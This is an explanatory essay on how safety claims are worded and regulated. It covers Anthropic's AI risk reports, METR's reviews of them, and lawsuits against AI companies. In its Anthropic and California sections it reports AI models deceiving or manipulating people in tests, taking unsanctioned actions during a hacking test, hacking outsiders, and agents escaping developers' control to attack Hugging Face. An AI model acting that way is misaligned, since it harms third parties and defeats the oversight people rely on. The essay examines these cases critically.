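Smokers could keep their old belief when the label changed to "gold" because the new word did not contradict it. They knew which pack had replaced which, and the smoke was as smooth as before. A swimmer who still thinks a sunscreen is waterproof, however, has to ignore the time limit on a bottle labeled "water resistant (40 minutes)". That label is therefore more likely to change beliefs, although this is an inference from the wording and not a finding about swimmers.

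The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is awkward because the word in brackets corrects the words before it, and a driver has to decide which to believe. A driver who has just completed 50 trips without touching the wheel will probably believe "Full Self-Driving".

Names seem to matter most to people who know little else about a product. The insurance institute's survey found large differences among people who knew only a product's name, while regular users' confidence followed a different order. If this holds for weapons, "less-lethal" would do more to inform a juror or a newspaper reader than an officer who has used a Taser 30 times and never seen anyone seriously hurt. That officer would need to hear about the people who died and where the darts hit them.

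"Less-lethal" is more informative than "gold" but less informative than "40 minutes". It contradicts the belief that the weapon cannot kill, whereas "gold" did not contradict the comparable belief about cigarettes, but it gives no figure to act on. A police department could use the insurance institute's method to find out what the term conveys, by asking people who know only the name "less-lethal launcher" whether it would be safe to fire one at someone's head.

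## How do AI developers word their safety claims now?

Anthropic made the best-known use of "harmless" in AI, but it does not use the word for the verdicts in its risk reports. In October 2025 it judged that its Claude models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that help cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it changed "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's reports show how one developer writes when it is trying to describe the risk that remains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. The reports don't show how OpenAI or Google word their claims, and because they are technical documents, they don't show what any company tells parents about a chatbot for teenagers.

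### What kinds of claim Anthropic makes

Most of the sentences in the table below come from two Anthropic documents. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to a small set of customers. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did when the UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills. The sentence about Claude Opus 4.6 is also Anthropic's, quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

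| Wording | Model and date | Kind of claim | Comparator or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the best-aligned model that we have released to date" | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Comparative | Anthropic's earlier models |
| "more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants" | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Comparative, and unfavourable | Earlier models from Anthropic and other developers, in certain tests |
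| "unsanctioned actions" in nine of 43 runs | Mythos 5, October 2026 | Measured | A hacking test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off |
| "We hope to improve assessments and mitigations over time" | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Purpose | None |
| "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An estimate, with a comparison | Anthropic's earlier models |

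None of these is an absolute claim. "Best-aligned" probably sounds closest to one, but it only ranks Mythos Preview against Anthropic's earlier models. A company whose earlier models behaved very badly could truthfully say the same about a model that behaved only slightly better. Anthropic also wrote that the model "appears to be" the best-aligned, and said in the next sentence that it sometimes takes "concerning actions" to get around obstacles.

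The measured claim is the easiest to check. Nine of 43 is about 21%, but a customer cannot treat that as the chance of trouble in ordinary work, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The count is also small, so if the institute ran the same test many more times, the rate could plausibly settle anywhere between about 11% and 35%. Anthropic explained that "unsanctioned actions" meant actions beyond the intended scope of the test, and that these affected real people and organisations. That could describe anything from a stray message to a break-in.

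"Very low" is an expert's estimate in words, which does not fit any of the four kinds of claim. Although it resembles a measured claim, it is not based on a count, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the sort Anthropic has in mind. Such an estimate is hard to refute. If nothing goes wrong for a year, that could mean the risk was very low or that Anthropic was lucky. Even a catastrophe would not strictly prove the estimate wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

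Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that their models' scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Her complaint is fair when applied to "very low" but a little harsh when applied to the nine-in-43 figure, which anyone with the institute's records could check.

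### "Very low, but not fully negligible"

The phrase first appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a formal argument about misalignment that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote for practice. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to writing such an argument once its models pass a certain level of capability, which they had not reached in 2025. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had published a complete one.

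Under the company's policy, the formal argument must explain how the company has reduced the risks to "acceptable levels", and people in the field often call such a document a safety case. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" instead because they were describing the existing level of risk, without arguing that it met a level set in advance. This is very close to the distinction in Guide 51, where a product is safe only if its risk is tolerable. Readers who learn that a risk is very low therefore still need to know whether it is low enough and who set the standard.

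The verdict was also limited to "sabotage risk", meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the verdict did not cover politically biased content or help for novices who want to make biological weapons. A model could therefore have a very low sabotage risk and still be bad for its users in familiar ways.

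It did not cover every Claude model either. Anthropic (2025) found that the argument applied to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues limited the claim to models deployed "as of Summer 2025", but the report came out in late October, when a reader using Sonnet 4.5 could easily have assumed that the verdict applied to that model.

### What changed in 2026

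Anthropic repeated the verdict almost word for word in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, and then changed it twice.

| Date | Main models | Verdict on misalignment risk | Are the model's honest mistakes included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Yes, in high-stakes situations |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | No |
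| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" | No |

The last column matters because the verdicts do not all describe the same thing. In February Anthropic listed three reasons why a model might do great damage: it might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only occasionally, or make "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes were high. In April it said that its assessment did not cover "honest mistakes", and it replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes", which seems to set a lower bar for harm. The April assessment therefore covered fewer causes and possibly more harms, which a reader who compares only the two verdicts will miss.

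Leaving out honest mistakes is defensible in a report about alignment. A model that deletes a hospital's records because it misread an instruction has a different fault from one that deletes them to hide something, and engineers would fix the two differently. But the hospital loses its records in both cases, and its managers would want to know that a finding of low misalignment risk doesn't cover misread instructions.

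Anthropic also stopped calling the danger "sabotage". Its company-wide risk report of February 2026 still listed "targeted sabotage" of safety research and "decision sabotage" within governments among the ways a model could do harm, but from April the company wrote of "undermining" research instead. "Sabotage" implies intent, whereas the April assessment covered harm "whether or not" the model intended it, so the milder word is probably more accurate. It also sounds less alarming, much as "intermediate force" sounds less like police work than "non-lethal weapons" does.

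Three days after publishing the April assessment, Anthropic corrected some of its wording to make its claims narrower. It clarified that certain passages, including one in the introduction, concerned only problems like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. In another passage, it specified that testers had tried to defeat one key part of a safety system, not the whole system. Anthropic listed both corrections on the first page after the cover, so returning readers could see what had changed, unlike readers of Taser's training slides.

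The change to "low" came in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed it to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a summary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company thought its arguments, taken at face value, supported "very low" for the main risks it examined, but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

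When the estimated risk is tiny, most of the real risk can come from the чance that the estimate is wrong, so being less sure of the estimate is a reason to raise it. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if its arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they are not (all these figures are invented). If it is 99% sure of the arguments, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 5,000. If its confidence falls to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 900, more than five times as high, even though neither the model nor the best guess about it has changed.

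In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also relied heavily on a few qualifying words. It divided the argument about misalignment into eight claims and graded them with words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". For example, it judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. It gave four lines of argument for this, and graded two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

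Several arguments can together support a conclusion more strongly than any one of them does alone, if they are at least partly independent. If four people with poor eyesight each report seeing a red car, the car was very likely red. But if all four heard about it from the same friend, their reports are no better evidence than one. Anthropic's four arguments are only partly independent. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its claims would fail if the first one, that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misconduct, were false.

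He also notes that Anthropic gave a "low" rating to the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model. The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the company could hardly have called the total "very low", whatever it thought of the other risks.

The missing numbers make it hard to tell how much the risk has grown. It rose between February and April but stayed "very low", so that category must cover both levels. It then rose to "low", which could mean it doubled or increased a hundredfold. Anthropic put no number on "very low", but it is more precise about severity. In April it prioritized ways a model could cause a "very large" increase in the likelihood of major harms from future AI, and a footnote gives the example of an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 2%, such a model would raise it to at least 3%.

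### Outside the technical documents

Words like "very" also get lost when other people repeat a claim. In February 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible", leaving out "very". In August Axios reported that the company had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low". Someone who read only these two stories would have seen "low" both times. A journalist who rounds 0.02% to "about zero" makes a similar mistake, but an editor can catch it by looking at the number.

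Companies also speak differently to different audiences. In 2026 Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says the letter described the incidents as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and that Anthropic later retreated from this. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better.

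The sentence in the letter made a stronger claim than anything in the table above. A misconfigured test can explain how a model was able to reach real systems, but it does not usually explain why the model attacked them. It might if the model believed that the systems were part of the exercise, but someone would have to check whether the model believed that. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, makes such a check difficult. Under this definition, a model's computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. According to the definition, full understanding might require tools that do not exist yet. A company that adopts it should therefore be cautious about telling lawmakers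 that an incident is not evidence of misaligned goals.

### Best-aligned and riskiest

Anthropic's two main claims about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were that it was the company's best-aligned model and that it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true, because alignment concerns how often a model misbehaves, while the risk also depends on how much people use the model and how much damage it does when it misbehaves.

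In the table below, a failure is an occasion when the model does something its developer and user would object to. All the figures are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 2 |
| Number of tasks | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total failures | 100 | 200 |
| Average harm per failure | $100 | $500 |
| Total harm | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The newer model is five times better aligned, since it fails on one task in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000. But people give it ten times as many tasks, so it fails twice as many times, and each failure does five times as much damage. The total harm is therefore ten times higher. Similarly, a hypothetical police weapon added to the number of deaths even though each use was 80 times less likely to kill than a shooting.

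The newer model fails less often, but each failure costs more, so the harm per task is ten cents for both models. A customer who switches to the newer model and gives it the same number of tasks is therefore no safer, even though the developer can truthfully advertise a large improvement in alignment.

Anthropic's explanation fits this pattern. It described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any earlier model and said that people gave it more autonomy. A more capable model can get around restrictions that would have stopped a weaker one. People also trust it with larger jobs and check its work less often, so a failure can do more harm before anyone notices. Anthropic wrote that it would expect little harm from a model that cannot reliably complete complex technical work and whose work humans review closely, but more harm from one that does the work of senior technical staff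 with very little oversight.

The company first estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, and then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the company's safeguards. "Best-aligned" refers only to the first estimate. If attempts become half as common but four times as likely to succeed, the number of successful attempts doubles.

The number of tasks is the easiest factor for a developer to control. If the developer in the example had limited the newer model to 50,000 tasks, the model would have failed ten times and done $5,000 of harm, half as much as the older model. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, and considered the risk from outside customers low enough to leave out of its assessment. But its own staff used the model heavily for coding and other work, sometimes without frequent human involvement.

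The example simplifies by adding up harm in small payments of $100 or $500. Anthropic was assessing whether a model might help cause a disaster, and that risk can't be added up this way because one failure among millions might account for nearly all of it. Even a very low failure rate would then be little comfort, and the harm from the worst failures would matter more than the average harm.

In the same document, Anthropic admitted to errors in how it had trained, monitored, evaluated and secured the model. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". A buyer told only that the model was the best-aligned so far would not have known about the errors or the warning.

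### What METR made of the claims

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in each of its reviews, but it has become more critical of the evidence. In October 2025 it accepted that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It graded each main claim on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and how far METR agreed. It fully agreed with the conclusions, but only "mostly" with two of the three general claims behind them. One of those two was that Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and METR complained that Anthropic had not specified how complex the tasks were.

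Anthropic's drafts improved under review. METR raised 17 minor and six significant issues with an earlier version, and nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new, in its final review. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what findings would overturn the conclusion. That would have made the "very low" claim much easier to test.

METR also used "very" inconsistently. In its October 2025 review, it called the risk "low" in the executive summary and called the risk from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4 "very low" in the body. No one seems to have objected at the time. Ten months later, the main change in Anthropic's verdict was the difference between those two phrases.

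In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

That is a sensible reason to believe the verdict in March, but Anthropic could not have given it when it released the model in February. It is also fairly weak evidence about catastrophes, just as 20 uses of a police weapon without a death say little about its death rate. A few weeks without incident can show that a model doesn't cause trouble every day, but not that it won't cause a disaster once in ten years.

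In the most instructive review, from May 2026, METR examined a different claim, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

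METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. But it agreed with the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. So Anthropic's statement was probably true, but its evidence did not establish it. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR took these into account in a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

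A headline such as "independent reviewers agree that the risk is very low" can obscure this distinction. Someone deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 could reasonably rely on the conclusion, but the criticism should matter more to anyone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's verdict on its next model, because a weak method can give the right answer once and the wrong one later. The next model, Mythos Preview, was considerably more capable, and METR's agreement in May covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

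By October 2026 METR was more critical of the evidence on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

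Their reason for agreeing strongly affects how "low" should be read. A toddler and a trained chef holding kitchen knives may both be unlikely to kill anyone, but only the toddler becomes more dangerous by growing stronger. If Claude's risk is low because it is still too weak, the verdict will not hold for long, since Anthropic keeps making its models more capable. A reader cannot tell from the word "low" alone which reason applies.

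Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only small changes after the company's comments, none of which affected the review's conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers could not know about one that a company had vetoed.

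METR published two more documents in November, after Anthropic had given it much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true, because Anthropic had set that threshold in advance as a sign that greater risks were approaching. People told only that the risk was low would have less time to prepare for those greater risks.

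The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if one fears a race. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A year earlier, in October 2025, the redactions to Anthropic's report had been small, and METR had judged them justified.

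## What does the law already require of AI safety claims?

METR could only criticise Anthropic's wording, but American officials can take a company to court for describing a product deceptively to its customers, even without a law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned deceptive commercial practices since 1938, and every state has a similar law.

### Judging "safe for teens" step by step

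The FTC (1983), which enforces the federal law, told Congress in a letter that it considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to find that anyone was actually misled.

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot to parents as "safe for teens". The first step is to work out how a reasonable parent would understand the claim. One parent might think that the company filters out sexual content, and another that the chatbot won't encourage a depressed 15-year-old to hurt herself. If both readings are reasonable and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. It therefore couldn't rely on the engineers' definition of "safe" (freedom from intolerable risk) unless parents understood the word that way. But it isn't liable for unreasonable misunderstandings,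 such as the FTC's example of a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The FTC also considers an advertisement's audience. It judges an advertisement aimed at children by its effect on a reasonable child, and one aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. The same sentence could therefore be acceptable in a technical paper but deceptive in an app store.

The agency also considers the overall impression a claim gives. A truthful explanation further down or in fine print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. A company that puts "safe for teens" in large letters and "may produce harmful content" in small ones is taking a legal risk.

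The second step, materiality, is easy to meet here because the FTC presumes that safety claims, and all express claims, matter to buyers.

Third, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, under a substantiation policy that the FTC applies alongside the deception test. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the product, the cost of testing, the harm if the claim is false and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises "safe for teens" in January and commissions its first study in March has broken this rule, even if the study supports the claim.

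This is stricter than requiring a claim to be true. Anthropic's claim about automated research, which METR thought probably true but poorly supported, could have broken the rule had it appeared in an advertisement. But the rule doesn't specify how many test conversations with simulated teenagers would be enough, and chatbot experts have had much less time to agree on this than experts on headache pills have.

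### When praise is too vague to test

The FTC generally ignores "puffery", obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously, such as "the best coffee in the world". But there are limits. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the agency found that the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable, even though it didn't think buyers expected an actual miracle.

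The word "safe" can be part of either puffery or a factual claim, as lawsuits against the ride company Uber show. Uber advertised the "safest rides on the road" and wrote that it was "committed to connecting you to the safest ride on the road", according to *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2015), a summary of a suit by California taxi firms. Uber asked the judge, Jon Tigar, to dismiss the suit, arguing that its advertising was mere puffery. Insurance Journal (2015) reports that Tigar cited "Going the distance to put people first" as an example of that argument. But he thought other statements could lead a reasonable customer to conclude that an Uber ride was "objectively and measurably safer" than a taxi. He let the false advertising claim continue without deciding whether Uber's statements were false. The taxi firms later dropped the suit, which Courthouse News says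 is typically a sign of a settlement.

Two other federal courts disagreed with him about nearly the same words. In *Greater Houston Transportation Company v. Uber Technologies* (2016), the court held that the promise of the safest ride "wherever you are around the world" was puffery because it was too sweeping for anyone to verify. It also dismissed "background checks you can trust" as a blanket generalisation. A New York court reached a similar result in *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2016).

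Under the Houston reasoning, Uber would have had to defend a modest claim like "safer than a Houston taxi," because someone could check it by comparing injuries per million miles. Oddly, the larger claim carried less legal risk for Uber because it was impossible to test.

Public prosecutors got a clearer result. The district attorneys of Los Angeles and San Francisco had accused Uber of misleading the public about its checks on drivers, and in April 2016 Uber settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $10 million, and a further $15 million if it broke the terms within two years (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, *Los Angeles and San Francisco County District Attorneys Reach $25 Million Settlement*, 2016).

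In *Settlement with District Attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles* (2016), Uber wrote that it had agreed not to use terms like "safest ride on the road" because "no means of transportation can ever be 100 percent safe". This reason applies better to "safe" than to "safest", since a ride can be the safest available and still be dangerous. The problem with "safest" was that Uber needed accident figures for its competitors to support the claim.

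The settlement binds only Uber, and no judge ruled on the phrase in approving it. But it shows that prosecutors will pursue this kind of wording, whatever judges have said in suits between competitors. An AI company that writes "we are committed to safety" can probably defend the sentence as puffery. "Safe for teens" is harder to defend that way, because it names a group of users, and parents are likely to take it seriously. "Our safest model yet" is in between, since the company could test the claim by comparing the model with its earlier ones.

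### Settled cases about AI claims

The best-known American case about an AI product's stated error rate is from Texas. Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system makes up. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would either explain what the figure meant and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

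A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is hard to demonstrate. Checking 100,000 summaries and finding no severe errors would have supported Pieces' claim but not proved it, because a product with a rate of exactly one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing that test. The company would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. Someone would also have had to decide which errors were severe. At the advertised limit, a hospital that drafts 1,000 summaries a day could expect a severe error every 100 days on average.

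The Texas remedy is better than Arizona's in the Taser case, because Pieces could keep its number as long as it explained it.

The FTC's closest case involved NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app for teenagers. According to *FTC Introduces Novel Ban in Its Settlement with NGL Labs*, a law blog's account, the company claimed that its "world class AI content moderation" could prevent cyberbullying. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged in 2024 that the app did not provide the safe environment NGL promised, and that NGL changed neither its marketing nor its AI after parents and teachers complained. The FTC announced that the settlement bars NGL from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. Later that year the FTC settled with Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, over allegedly false claims about what the scanners could do.

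Since then the agency has mostly pursued other kinds of claim. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave, none of them mainly about safety. Workado's case is still relevant because it concerned a numerical claim. The company advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, and the FTC alleged that its accuracy on ordinary text was 53%.

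A company can end up paying much less than the judgment against it. Air AI settled claims about earnings and refunds with an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that its operators could not afford this and would pay only $50,000.

The FTC also opened an inquiry in September 2025, asking companies about chatbots that act as companions, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* describes. Opening an inquiry does not mean the FTC has accused the companies of wrongdoing.

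### The states against OpenAI and Character.AI

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. The table lists four actions from 2026, all based on allegations that the companies may be able to rebut.

| Who acted | What officials say the company told people | What officials allege | Where the matter stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | ChatGPT is safe to use, including for teenagers | OpenAI knew that it often gave false or dangerous information | A federal judge returned the case to state court in September |
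| Eight states, October | ChatGPT is safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers | It gave dangerous medical advice and harmed children | Lawsuits filed; OpenAI points to the protections it has built in |
| About 40 states, October | Character.AI is harmless entertainment | The company knew that its chatbots posed serious risks | A notice in a bankruptcy court, not a lawsuit |
| California, November | OpenAI kept its test models under strict control | It missed signs that they had escaped | Lawsuit filed |

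Florida's case comes closest to the "safe for teens" example. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of targeting families with assurances about safety, and cites a LinkedIn post whose web address includes the words "chatgpt helps keep teens safe by default". Read literally, this is a weak claim, because "helps" would be true if the protections prevented any harm at all. But a parent may remember only "teens safe by default", and under the FTC's approach that reading counts if it is reasonable.

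Florida also objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". This objection seems weaker, because the statement is hard to test and resembles the Uber wording that two courts called puffery. Besides challenging OpenAI's statements, Florida accuses the company of failing to warn users about the dangers. If Florida wins, it can seek up to $10,000 for each violation that OpenAI knew or should have known was deceptive or unfair.

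The case has since moved back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that the state then went far beyond asking for new wording and wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until it adds safety measures.

*Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) lists the eight states that followed in October as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. The medical allegation appears in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). That is a purpose claim and gives no failure rate for the protections.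 Arizona had obtained only new wording from Taser's maker, but this time it sued (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. State investigations began after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide and identified "potential" violations of consumer law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). The word "harmless" is the states' summary of the company's marketing, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so the company may never have used it.

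The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and users' private chats on 1 December. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Because of the bankruptcy, a court may never decide whether the marketing was deceptive, and even if one did, a fine would be unlikely to deter a company that has already run out of money.

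California's suit concerns what OpenAI told the general public. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had misled people by assuring them that it monitored such models closely and tested them in secure environments. The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

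These assurances are easier to test than a claim that a product is "safe". Whether someone was watching the models in July 2026 is a question of fact, and OpenAI's own records should help answer it. A developer that describes its precautions instead of calling its product safe is therefore making a promise that a court can check in detail.

### Rules written for AI

California sued under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but it also has a law about this kind of statement. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

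The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It probably covers Anthropic's "very low" verdicts on misalignment risk, at least in part. It almost certainly doesn't cover "safe for teens", because harm to 1,000 teenagers in 1,000 separate conversations would not meet the definition.

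The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith is no defence to an FTC charge of deception, so the rules are more lenient toward a developer that makes an honest mistake about a catastrophe than toward a shop that makes one about a toaster. This may be sensible, because a developer has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, whereas a toaster maker can count past fires. A harsher rule might also discourage developers from publishing their estimates.

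New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. The word "knowingly" makes a violation harder to prove. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

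The European Union's AI Act deals less with what companies say in public. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, to reduce the risk from each hazard until they judge what remains acceptable. Under Article 13 they must tell the organisations that use the system how accurate it is, and in what foreseeable circumstances it could endanger people's health, safety or rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

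This is close to the approach of Guide 51, and it gives buyers useful information. But the provider decides what is acceptable, and the information goes to the school or employer that buys the system, not necessarily to the pupil or job applicant. A general chatbot for teenagers would not usually count as high-risk.

### What companies must tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public have a stronger reason to describe risks plainly. They must list the main risks to their business, and if the document for a new share offering includes a material misstatement or omission, investors can recover losses from the company even if it did not intend to mislead them. Under a 1995 federal law, investors generally cannot sue a publicly traded company over a forecast that proves wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.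 This protection does not cover a company's first public offering.

A company may therefore tell customers how well its product works and investors how badly it could fail, and both statements can be true. A parent who wants to know what worries a chatbot's maker might learn more from the company's filings than from its page for parents.

Such warnings have weaknesses. A company loses little by listing another risk, so the lists grow long, and they seldom give probabilities. They can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company. They alleged that it had left its security warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' private data. An AI company would risk the same kind of suit if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape control when it knew of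 80 cases in which they had.

### Why saying less can be safer

Liability can also make safety claims less informative. Suppose one company that sells chatbots to families writes that it "cares deeply about young people", and another writes that its chatbot gave 12 dangerous answers in 5,000 test conversations about self-harm. The second company has told parents much more, but a lawyer can check its figure, challenge its definition of "dangerous" and use the 12 answers to show that it knew about the problem. The first company's statement gives a lawyer almost nothing to use. Pieces attracted an investigation by publishing a number, and might well have avoided one by calling its summaries "highly accurate" instead.

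Leaving out safety information is often lawful too. The FTC noted in 1983 that an omission is not always deceptive, even when the missing information would benefit consumers. When Uber agreed to stop using the slogan "safest ride on the road", its settlement did not require it to publish accident rates instead. Uber first published national counts of fatal crashes and sexual assaults in December 2019, more than three years later.

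But a company that says nothing can still lose in court. Both juries that found against Taser's maker over deaths did so because it had failed to warn police, and Florida makes a similar accusation against OpenAI. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

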